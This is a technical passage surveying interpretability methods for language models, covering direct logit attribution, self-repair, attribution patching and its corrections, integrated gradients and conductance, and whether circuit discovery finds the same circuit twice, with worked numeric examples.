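The direct score gives a predicted logit of L - D after the component is removed. The actual logit differs from this by (S / S' - 1) × (L - D), because removal changes the normalisation divisor from S to S'. The difference is positive when the divisor shrinks and the remaining components favour the token.

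Suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and its closest rival's is 9, both measured from the average over the vocabulary. A head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and nothing to the rival's, and removing the head reduces the divisor from S to S', where S / S' = 1.02.

| | Before removal | After removal, old divisor | After removal, new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct token | 10 | 9.50 | 9.69 |
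| Rival | 9 | 9.00 | 9.18 |
| Difference | 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The correct token's logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50, which is a repair of 38% when measured on that logit alone. The rival token's logit rises, however, so the difference between the two falls by 0.49 and the choice between them is hardly repaired.

Rushing and Nanda confirmed that the divisor shrinks. For one head in Pythia-160M, it shrank on 90.7% of the tokens to which the head contributed most. In that model's last layer, the attention and feed-forward parts read the same input, so no component comes after a last-layer head and only the normalisation can compensate for its removal. Across many layers, the normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution on average. They treat this figure as rough because they limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating.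 Since they measured a single token's logit, much of this compensation may leave the model's preference between the leading tokens unchanged, as in the example.

Raw logits can be even more misleading in other models. Oskin found a typical target logit of -77.8 in GPT-2, so a 1% change in the divisor moves it by about 0.8. He removed progressively more components and compared the fall in the target's logit with the fall in its margin over the strongest rival. Typically, in 39% of cases in GPT-2, 30% in OLMo-2 1B and 5% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, one measure indicated that the removal had helped and the other that it had harmed. Oskin prefers the margin because a shift common to all logits cancels out of it. A change in the divisor scales the logits, so it still affects the margin, but only in proportion to the margin's own size.

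### Erasure of earlier output

A direct score can also be too high when a later component erases what an earlier one wrote. If one head adds 3 to a logit and a later head reads that output and adds -2.7, direct logit attribution gives each a large score, although together they add only 0.3.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer model with eight heads per layer. They measured how much of a component's output b is still present in a later vector a:

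projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

The ratio is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if none of it remains. On 300 samples of the training data, the output of head 0.2, in the first layer, stayed in the stream almost unchanged through the second layer and nearly vanished in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of that output.

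The later heads could write in the opposite direction to head 0.2 without reacting to it. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the input that determines what the six heads write, and left the rest of the stream unchanged. With this change, 91% of head 0.2's output remained after the third layer's attention, compared with 12% in the normal run.

Next they computed how much the writing and the erasure each contributed to the logit difference between the model's two most likely tokens. The two contributions had a correlation of -0.70, and on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution.

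They also built four prompts on which the direct score misleads. In one, the model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and head 0.2 gets a high score for favouring "bottom" over "top". They then gave the head 300 unrelated texts while keeping the rest of the comparison the same. Its score hardly changed, whereas the scores of four other high-scoring heads changed drastically. Head 0.2 therefore wasn't using the words about the cupboard. The test doesn't show whether the head gives "bottom" a small constant advantage on every text, because it measured the direct score, not the model's output.

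Partial erasure is also common in models much larger than GELU-4L. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the stream during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the vectors from neighbouring layers tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about -0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. GPT-2 and Phi did not show this pattern.

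To test for a causal link, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output within the input to the next layer. The next layer's opposition to that output increased roughly linearly with its strength. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles self-repair. Layers fully reversed some directions in the previous layer's output and reinforced others. These are measurements of directions in the residual stream, so they do not show how much of any token's direct score disappears.

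### Too much credit for late layers

Direct scores also tend to favour late layers, because the outputs of components there align more closely with the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. In Oskin's own model, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. Yet removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% when the top 16 were removed from the earlier half. Counting changed predictions is a coarse test, but a twofold difference in importance should have produced a wider gap.

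Oskin notes that this result does not always hold in models trained by others. His survey of twelve such models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, does show that direct scores concentrate near the output. In the eleven models he checked for this, the last quarter of the layers held 55% to 93% of the components that made up 90% of a prediction's net direct score. He also searched for small sets of components that could reproduce a prediction when every other component at that position was set to zero. The last quarter held 28% to 76% of the components in those sets, still more than the 25% that an even spread would give.

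Direct scores are nevertheless useful for finding components that affect predictions. In all twelve models, removing the 8 to 64 highest-scoring components was enough to change the typical prediction, while removing up to about a hundred random ones changed fewer than 5% of predictions. The scores are less reliable as estimates of how much removing components lowers the target's logit. In Oskin's own model, removing the top 4, 16 or 64 components lowered it by 42%, 50% and 47% of the sum of their scores, respectively.

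### What path patching adds

Path patching can show where the missing damage went, because it changes a component's output for one receiver at a time:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every component's output.
2. Obtain a replacement for the sender's output, for example from another prompt.
3. Recompute the receiver as though the sender had written the replacement, while every other component keeps its saved output.
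4. Put the receiver's new output into the original run and measure the change in the logits.

If the receiver is the final sum, path patching measures the sender's direct effect, because no later head or neuron can react. This let Wang, Variengien and colleagues identify the name movers even though backup heads compensate for much of the damage from removing them. If the receiver is a later head, path patching tests whether that head responds to the sender. Janiak and colleagues used it this way, with zeros as the replacement, to show that the third-layer heads were erasing head 0.2's output.

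Rushing and Nanda's accounting puts the pieces together. The total effect of removing a head is the sum of four changes:

- the loss of its own direct contribution
- the changes in the direct contributions of later heads
- the changes in those of later feed-forward layers
- the effect of the new divisor.

Path patching can divide the second and third items further, but there are many paths to test. Llama-7B has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, before counting neurons or chains of three or more components.

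### What joint removal adds

McGrath and colleagues describe backup and erasure with two toy models in which the later component compensates fully, but the table uses a compensation of 70%. Component A adds 3 to a logit, and B is a later component that reacts to A. In the first row, B adds 2.1 only when A is removed. In the second, B subtracts 2.1 as long as A is present.

| Role of B | Logit from A and B together | Change if A is removed | Change if B is removed | Change if both are removed |
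|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3.0 | -0.9 | 0 | -3.0 |
| Erasure | 0.9 | -0.9 | +2.1 | -0.9 |

In both rows, A's direct score is 3 and removing it causes a loss of 0.9, so these two numbers are not enough to distinguish backup from erasure. Removing both components shows the difference. The joint loss is more than three times the sum of the separate losses if B is a backup, whereas removing B in addition to A makes no difference if B is an eraser.

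Joint removal can also have a smaller effect than the separate removals suggest. *Accordion* (2026) studies a language model that runs some of its layers twice. Skipping the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time raised the loss by a total of 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but skipping all three together raised it by only 8.07. For four groups of three neighbouring layers, the joint increase was 15% to 33% of the sum of the separate increases. For four groups of layers spaced four apart, it was 96% to 103%. This resembles the AND gate, where adding up the effects of separate removals counts the same loss more than once. Neighbouring layers may depend on each other's second pass in this way, while distant ones contribute almost independently.

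To find backups, a researcher has to choose which components to remove together. Even testing all pairs would miss a component with two backups, each able to take over alone.

### Whether a compensated component matters

Rushing and Nanda ask whether a head with a high direct contribution is irrelevant or important if other components fully compensate for its removal. The argument for calling it irrelevant is that the output stays the same without it. This result matters most to someone who wants to delete components to make a model smaller, or disable them to suppress an answer.

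The argument for measuring direct contribution is that removal creates a situation that never occurs in normal use. In the intact run, the name movers copy the name, even though the backup heads would have copied it if the name movers had been removed. Rushing and Nanda also warn that some repair may be a side effect of putting the model in unusual internal states, as with the shrinking divisor, and suggest freezing the divisor or using path patching to limit this.

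Which score is more accurate depends partly on why the two differ. When a later component erases an output, little of that output reaches the logits even in the intact run, so the small effect of removal is more accurate than the large direct score. When a backup takes over after removal, the direct score better describes the intact run, and the removal score better predicts what happens without the component. A researcher who knows only that the two scores differ can't tell which case applies.

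Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair a manageable problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after losing much of their measured effect, and only borderline components are likely to be misclassified. McGrath and colleagues are more worried about automated searches that rank components by removal, because they expect the model to compensate more for the loss of important components than unimportant ones. For example, if a head adds 3 to the answer's logit and the model repairs 70% of the loss, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.9, so it ranks below an unrepaired head that adds 1.

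Self-repair may also be limited to certain kinds of work. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models do not repair the heads that attend to the previous token or the induction heads that continue repeated sequences. They suggest that models may need these basic operations on every prompt. However, they measured repair only in direct contributions to the logits, so their results provide little evidence about heads that mainly supply information to later components, such as previous-token heads.

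## Gradient estimates when the prediction is already confident

Exact patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count each neuron at each token position separately, which gives 2.7 billion patches for Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of patching from gradients. A gradient gives the slope of an output measure with respect to an internal activation, and one backward pass yields the slopes for all activations at once. The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same while the activation changes, which can be badly wrong when the model is already confident.

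### Attribution patching

The basic method is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, presents as a linear approximation to activation patching:

estimated effect = (clean activation - corrupted activation) · slope of the measure

If the activation is a vector, such as a head's output, the formula multiplies the difference by the slopes entry by entry and adds up the products. The slopes come from the run that receives the patch, which is the corrupted run in denoising and the clean run in noising. In noising, the difference in brackets also changes sign. Unlike direct logit attribution, the formula estimates a total effect, because the slopes include effects that pass through all later components.

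Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster. The scores of the heads in one layer add up to the score of the whole attention layer, but scores from different layers overlap because an early head's score includes its effect through later heads.

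On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the estimates were close to exact patching for head outputs, the parts inside a head and most layer outputs. They were poor for the first feed-forward layer and the whole residual stream. Normalisation explains part of the error. Suppose the stream is (1, 0), a patch replaces it with (0, 1), and the next layer divides the vector by its length. The exact result is (0, 1). Scaling a vector does not change its normalised form, so the slope along the vector's own direction is zero. The linear estimate therefore leaves the first entry at 1 and gives (1, 1).

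Freezing the divisor gives the right answer here. Kramár and colleagues show that it helps when the old and new vectors have similar lengths but very different directions. It mostly adds error when the two vectors are close together, as they are when a patch changes only one head or neuron.

### Slopes at the two ends

Suppose only two tokens are possible and one component decides between them. In the corrupted run, the right token's logit is 4 below the wrong token's, and patching in the component's clean output puts it 4 above. The right token's log-probability rises by 4.0, from -4.02 to -0.02. The slope of the log-probability with respect to the logit difference is 1-p, where p is the right token's probability, so a gradient estimate of this rise depends heavily on where the researcher measures the slope.

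| Where the slope comes from | Slope | Slope × 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident end, logit difference 4 | 0.018 | 0.14 |
| Other end, logit difference -4 | 0.982 | 7.86 |
| Average over all points between | 0.5 | 4.0 |

Noising uses the slope at the confident end and underestimates the effect 28-fold. Denoising uses the slope at the other end and overestimates it almost twofold. If the measure is the logit difference, the slope is 1 everywhere and both directions give the exact change of 8. If the measure is probability, the curve is nearly flat at both ends, so both directions give an estimate of 0.14, while the actual change is 0.96.

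KL divergence from the clean run is even less suitable for noising. Its gradient in that run is zero, so every component gets a score of zero.

Output saturation does less harm to a ranking than you might expect from these numbers. On a single prompt, it shrinks all the scores by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. With a two-token vocabulary, the slope of the log-probability with respect to any activation is 1-p times the slope of the logit difference, and 1-p is the same for every component. With a larger vocabulary, the factor is still 1-p, but the logit difference uses the average of the wrong tokens' logits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single wrong token's logit.

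Averaging over prompts can change the ranking of components, because a prompt on which the right token has a probability of 99% gets a fiftieth of the weight of one on which it has 50%. Even on one prompt, the gradient estimate treats helpful and harmful components symmetrically, but exact patching does not. If the right token's logit leads by 4, a patch that removes the lead lowers the log-probability by 0.67, and one that doubles the lead raises it by only 0.018. The gradient predicts a change of 0.07 in each direction.

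Kramár and colleagues used log-probability for their main tests. They note that logit difference might make attribution patching look more accurate than it is, because logit difference is linear in the final logits, and that it depends on which wrong token is chosen. For Pythia-12B on name completion, they found little sign that the choice of measure affects how well the method ranks components. The method did noticeably worse in denoising than in noising on this task, and they have no satisfactory explanation for the difference.

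### Saturated attention

Replacing log-probability with a logit difference removes saturation at the output but leaves the nonlinear functions inside the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports estimation errors almost as large under logit difference as under the probability measures, which suggests that most of the error in that test arose inside the model.

An attention head also uses a softmax to compute its attention weights. The head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each position it can read from, and the softmax converts the products of the query with each key into weights. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position follows the same S-shaped curve as in the two-token example.

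Suppose one position in an attention head leads all others by 6 before the softmax and gets 99.75% of the attention, and a patch turns this lead into a deficit of 6. Based on the slope in the clean run, the attention weight should fall by 3 percentage points, but it actually falls by 99.5. The head can therefore be essential to the answer and still get a score near zero. Output saturation shrinks all scores on a prompt together, but this error affects only components that feed into a saturated attention weight, so it changes the ranking even on a single prompt.

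Kramár and colleagues correct the error by computing the attention step exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the model:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save the queries and keys.
2. Combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys to get the attention weights that each query patch would produce.
3. Multiply the change in the attention weights by the slope of the measure with respect to those weights.

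Keys need an additional shortcut, because changing one key affects the attention at every later position. When one position's weight changes, the weights of all the other positions stay in the same proportion to each other, so a single number for each query-key pair describes the whole change. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

### Effects that cancel

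Attribution patching can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. If a head adds 3 to a logit and a later layer removes 2.7, the head's total effect is 0.3. But if the gradient overestimates the amount removed by 10%, the estimated total effect is only 0.03. Heads whose output is largely erased by later layers, like head 0.2 in GELU-4L, are the obvious candidates for this error.

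The correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the slopes that pass through that layer's output. It then averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. In a model with 36 layers, the pass that blocks the erasing layer gives an estimate of 3 for the head. The pass that blocks the head's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 34 gives 0.03. GradDrop divides the sum by 35 instead of 36 to exclude the head's own layer, which gives 0.11. This is still below the true effect of 0.3, but it is almost four times the original estimate and may be enough to put the head on the list of components to check.

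Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons in Pythia-12B on a prompt about which country a city is in. Plain attribution patching had greatly underestimated the neurons' effects, and GradDrop recovered them. Two of the neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

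### Gains from the corrections

Kramár and colleagues tested the method with both corrections, called AtP\*, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They assumed that a researcher would patch components exactly in order of their estimated scores, starting with the highest. They then compared methods by the number of forward passes needed to find the truly most important components, including the passes for computing the estimates.

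Plain attribution patching took less computation than patching components in random order, patching random subsets, or patching fixed blocks and searching the most influential ones. The corrections further reduced the number of missed components. Computing attention exactly produced most of the improvement for attention on the city prompt. GradDrop helped mainly with single prompts. Cancellation depends on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces the problem, and GradDrop's backward passes may not be worth the extra computation. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For a larger set, they recommend using only the attention correction for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

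This test measures how well the estimates rank components, not how accurate the estimated sizes are. It also tolerates overrated components, because exact patching exposes them. Underrated components are a more serious problem because they rank too low for a researcher to check.

To limit that risk, Kramár and colleagues propose patching random subsets of the components outside the top of the list. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test gives an upper bound on the effect of any component the list missed, at a confidence level such as 99%. The test assumes that effects roughly add. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for one component is off by the sum of its interactions multiplied by the share of components in each subset. Kramár and colleagues therefore kept that share at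 1% or 3%.

### Averaging slopes along a path

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one end with an average over the whole path. In the two-token example this gives 0.5 × 8 = 4.0, the exact change. Dai and colleagues were early to apply the idea to language models. They raised a feed-forward neuron's activation from zero to its normal value, averaged the slope of the correct answer's probability along the way, and called the highest-scoring neurons knowledge neurons.

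Circuit discovery methods usually score the connections between components. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the linear estimate to connections by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the slope of the measure with respect to the receiver's input. This method, called edge attribution patching (EAP), still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. They report that it outperformed the existing automated methods, which relied on activation patching.

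Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov combined the two ideas in 2024 as EAP-IG. The method mixes the input vectors of the corrupted and clean prompts in K evenly spaced steps, takes the slopes at each mixture, and computes

score = (clean activation - corrupted activation) × average of the K slopes

Each step needs its own forward and backward pass, but the number of passes doesn't depend on the number of connections. In the two-token example, if the logit difference rises evenly along the path, 8 steps starting from the corrupted end give 4.48 and 200 steps give 4.02.

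A component's score can differ from its patching effect even when the scores sum to the exact total. If two identical components each supply half of the change in the logit difference, integrated gradients give each its Shapley value of 2.0. Removing one lowers the log-probability by only 0.67, so its score is about three times its patching effect.

### Conductance

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, although the activation may move much further in some steps than in others. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each slope by the distance the activation moves in that step:

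conductance = sum over steps of (slope at step k) × (activation at step k+1 - activation at step k)

This quantity, called conductance, comes from earlier work on neural networks. The resulting search method is CEAP.

Integrated gradients and conductance give different results in the two-token example if the logit difference rises quickly at first. Let t be the share of the clean prompt in the mixture, and let the logit difference be -4 + 8 × (2t - t²). The logit difference then covers three quarters of its range by the halfway point, and most of the mixtures lie near the confident end, where the slope is small. With very many steps, integrated gradients give 2.5 instead of 4.0. Conductance still gives 4.0, because it gives little weight to steps in which the logit difference hardly changes.

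Wu and colleagues prove that conductance has a property they call additive order preservation, and that integrated gradients lack it. The property applies when the output is a sum of separate branches. If holding one branch at its corrupted value changes the output more than holding another branch at its own corrupted value, the first must get the larger absolute score.

A small example shows how integrated gradients can fail. As t goes from 0 to 1, branch A's activation is t and branch B's is 2t - t², so both activations go from 0 to 1. Branch A's output equals its activation, and branch B's output is 0.9 times the square of its activation.

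| Branch | Actual change in output | Integrated gradients | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 |

Integrated gradients rank B first, although A matters more. B's activation is near 1, where the slope is steep, for much of the path, but most of its change happens earlier, where the slope is shallower. Conductance avoids this error because it adds up slope times change in activation along each branch's own path, and that sum is exactly the change in the branch's output.

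The theorem is less informative about whole transformers. The residual stream is a sum, but later layers apply nonlinear functions to it, and components in different layers depend on one another. Wu and colleagues argue that sums are still instructive because any smooth function is approximately a sum of separate terms when the changes are small. But saturation is a problem when the changes are not small, so this argument doesn't guarantee the right order in the cases that motivated the method. A more general property still holds for transformers. If a set of connections together determines the output and none is upstream of another, their conductances add up to the model's whole change in the measure.

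For GPT-2 and Pythia models, Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both EAP-IG and CEAP, so the more accurate weights required no extra computation. The two methods produced about equally faithful circuits, and CEAP's were at least as stable when the prompts changed. Wu and colleagues measured logit differences for name completion and differences in total probability for tasks with several correct tokens. They left KL divergence out of their main results because rounding sometimes reduced a token's probability to exactly zero, as in Pythia-160M, which makes the divergence infinite.

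### Carrying a logit backwards

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* also avoids saturation at the output, by starting from a token's logit. It takes the token's column of the unembedding matrix and carries it backwards through the layers. This requires one forward and one backward pass, and no corrupted prompt. The result at each layer is a vector showing which direction in the residual stream would raise the logit, after allowing for the layers above. Multiplying a component's output by that vector gives the component's score.

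Inside the layers, the method replaces some slopes with ratios. In a gated feed-forward layer, one factor in each neuron's activation is z/(1 + exp(-z)), where z is the factor's input. At z = -4, this factor is -0.07. Multiplying the local slope by the input predicts +0.21, which has the wrong sign. The method instead multiplies the input by the ratio of value to input, 0.018, which gives the correct -0.07. In attention layers, the method combines separate contributions through the queries, keys and values. It still uses a local approximation for the attention softmax, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the logit.

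The method was tested on input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. The test recorded the probability of the correct answer with the highest-scoring tokens' vectors replaced by zeros, and again with only those tokens kept and the rest zeroed. The table gives the average probability when those tokens are kept minus the average when they are removed, so higher is better.

| Method | Factual sentences | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
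|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Average attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On factual sentences, ranking input tokens by a single gradient is hardly better than ranking them at random. Averaging gradients along a path helps on all three tasks, but simple attention weights do better than either gradient method. The test is hard for any linear estimate because zeroing whole input vectors is a large change. It also covers only input tokens, and heads or neurons may behave differently.

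### Learning which components to keep

Gradient scores treat each component largely by itself, although a circuit depends on how its components work together. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn the scores by trying out many combinations. All components start with a score of zero, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random number k, the number of components to keep.
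2. Give each component a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with its score, such that the weights add up to k.
3. Run the model with each component's output mixed from two sources: its normal output, multiplied by the weight, and its output on a counterfactual prompt, multiplied by one minus the weight.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and adjust the scores by gradient descent.

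For example, three components with scores of 2, 0 and -2 get weights of 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 when k is 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 when k is 2. Every weight rises with k, so a larger circuit always includes the smaller ones. The final scores give a single ranking, and a researcher can form a circuit of any size by taking components from the top.

The method extends the gradient methods. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores equal a form of integrated gradients. All scores start equal, so every component gets the same weight, k divided by the number of components. Choosing k at random therefore amounts to choosing a random point on the path between the two prompts. Later steps compute gradients in partly assembled circuits, where the more useful components have higher weights. A component's score can then fall if other components already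 do its work.

They tested the method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues introduced in 2025. It has 12 combinations of model and task, using four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks include name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. For circuits of ten sizes between 0.1% and 100% of the components, the benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit with its output on the counterfactual prompt. It measures faithfulness as

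faithfulness = (circuit's logit difference - difference with everything replaced) / (full model's difference - difference with everything replaced)

The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. On the benchmark's secret test set, Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on average for connections, and the next-best entry scored 1.95. Matryoshka attribution beat the next-best entry by 46% to 343% across the combinations. On the public test set, where Arora and colleagues tuned and ran the competing methods themselves, it did significantly better than all of them, including input × gradient and integrated gradients, for both components and connections.

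Output saturation can't explain this lead, because the gradient methods also used logit difference. Part of the lead may come from training on the same quantity that the benchmark scores, whereas integrated gradients follow a fixed formula. More importantly, a high CPR does not mean a close match with the model. Circuits that reproduced the model's logit difference exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that many circuits produce a much larger logit difference than the full model, which can happen when they leave out components that work against the answer. Leaving out these components raises CPR but makes the circuit a less accurate description of the model's computation.

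CPR also gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with up to 10% of the components account for only 10% of the area, while those with more than 50% account for half of it. A random order scores about 0.25 merely because faithfulness must reach 1 once all components are included.

Arora and colleagues point out both problems and add a second score, compactness, which measures how often the circuit ranks the original answer above the counterfactual one. The score cannot exceed 1, and it is averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more influence. They report that Matryoshka attribution also does well on compactness, including for single neurons. Its ranking of components differs from those of the other methods mainly in where it places the feed-forward layers.

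The same procedure can score weights. Arora and colleagues used it to find which weight changes from fine-tuning lead Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base-model values was enough to remove the refusals while keeping the model's other abilities.

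## Whether the same circuit is found twice

Researchers often use component scores to find a circuit. A circuit is more convincing as an explanation if the same method finds it again on other prompts and if its measured faithfulness does not depend on small details of the test. Recent studies have found problems with both.

### From scores to a circuit

Wu and colleagues follow the usual procedure:

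1. Score every connection on many pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and average the scores.
2. Keep the connections with the largest absolute scores, up to a chosen number.
3. Drop any that now lead nowhere or receive nothing.
4. Run the model on a clean prompt while holding every other connection at its value from the corrupted prompt.

As in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, faithfulness is the change in the measure between the two prompts for the circuit, divided by the same change for the full model. An empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Wu and colleagues report unfaithfulness, the distance of this ratio from 1.

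Suppose a model has five connections with additive effects on the logit difference of +2.1, -1.4, +0.9, +0.2 and -0.1. The full model's logit difference rises by 1.7, from -1.0 on the corrupted prompt to 0.7 on the clean one.

| Connections kept | Change in the circuit | Faithfulness | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
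| 4 | 1.8 | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The circuit with one connection looks better than the one with two because the second connection works against the answer and the circuit lacks the others that offset it. Choosing the three most helpful connections instead of the three largest would give a faithfulness of 1.88, meaning the circuit would favour the answer much more strongly than the model does.

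### New samples of prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard reported in 2025 that EAP-IG, which averages gradients between two prompts, finds noticeably different circuits when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Wu and colleagues examined this in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B. Their tasks were name completion, choosing a later year, and subject-verb agreement, where "The books on the table" takes a plural verb.

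For each task, they started with about 10,000 prompts, drew four samples of 1,000, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared all six pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 1,000 connections each have an index of 0.67 if they share 800 connections and 0.33 if they share 500.

Circuits from CEAP, which weights the gradients by how far each activation moves, overlapped at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Both methods were run on the same model and prompts, so some of the instability must come from the scoring method. However, CEAP's circuits were not consistently more faithful. Two quite different selections of connections can therefore score about equally well on the faithfulness test, so the test is a poor way to tell which selection is right.

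### New templates

Rephrasing the prompts changes the circuit much more. Wu and colleagues used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, written from different templates for one task. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no connections in common, though circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also depended on the template for the other two tasks and in Pythia-160M.

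In one case, Wu and colleagues took the circuit found for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" and tested it on the prompt "The teachers the parent". The circuits for the two prompts had 712 and 754 connections, respectively, and shared 164. On the second prompt, the full model gave the correct verb form a probability 0.12 higher than the incorrect form, and the prompt's own circuit gave it a probability 0.07 higher. The first prompt's circuit gave the correct form a probability 0.22 lower than the incorrect form.

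Wu and colleagues conclude that a circuit can push the model in the opposite direction on a new template, but the result could also mean that the first circuit has no effect on the second prompt. Everything outside the circuit comes from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the other verb form, so the model would probably favour the wrong form even with an empty circuit.

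They also argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because a task can be worded in countless ways. They checked whether models whose weights are mostly zero, which Leo Gao and colleagues trained to be easier to interpret, use one circuit for all templates. For a task about closing quotation marks in Python code, the average Jaccard index between the circuits for different templates was 0.31 in a model with 3.7 million nonzero weights out of 110 million, and 0.37 in an ordinary model of similar quality. For a task about "else" and "elif", it was 0.39 in both models.

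These circuits contained about 5% of all connections, so two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03. An index of 0.31 to 0.39 means the circuits for two templates share roughly half of their connections. How much a circuit depends on the template therefore varies, and the near-total separation in GPT-2 small is an extreme case. Making the models sparser raised the overlap between templates, but it also raised the overlap between different tasks, so the increase may only mean that more components serve several purposes.

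The method in *Beyond Patching* computes the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for several paraphrases of each prompt, averages these gradients, and looks for directions that many prompts share. It needs no corrupted prompts. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, it performed about as well as methods related to EAP, or better, on twelve tasks. It produces a single ranking for the whole task, so if a model uses separate circuits for separate templates, the ranking combines them without showing which template needs which part.

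### Different circuits with the same function

The circuits found by two searches can overlap little even when the model computes the answer the same way. For instance, a search can keep one input of an OR gate and discard the other, and tiny differences between samples may decide which one it keeps.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested whether the same circuit is found again when the prompts use more or less common words but the task stays the same. In the main task, the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". The study used four bands of word frequency and a control with a natural mix of words. It ran three searches per condition in each of five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits. Each search used ACDC, which tests connections one at a time and removes those that have little effect when patched.

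The circuits for different bands had clearly different connections, and those for rare words were larger. Their functions were nevertheless much the same:

- Connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands.
- In the four larger models, the connections common to most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
- Swapping internal activations between runs on common and rare words showed that the two were interchangeable.

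Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. A smaller test on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

To check that these tests can detect a real difference, the study trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue required copying from the prompt and the other required recalling a memorised pair. Ablation showed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the circuit tests then detected the difference. The main result does not rule out very small effects, because the tests could reliably detect only advantages of about 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points or more. The study also did not examine individual token positions or features within a component.

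The two studies are compatible, because one changed the words and the other changed the sentence structure. Different templates may require different computations. The verb must agree with the second noun in "The teachers the parent", but with the first in "The books on the table". The near-zero overlap only suggests that the mechanisms differ. Establishing this would require systematically testing each template's circuit on the others, with an empty circuit for comparison. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends repeating the search and keeping the connections that appear in most runs.

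### Extreme scores on single prompts

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Evaluation Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that a circuit can be faithful on average but very unfaithful on individual prompts. Wu and colleagues identified a separate circuit for each prompt and the scores still varied greatly, which ruled out sharing one circuit across many prompts as the main cause. On one subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, the unfaithfulness was 0.27 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 with a larger circuit.

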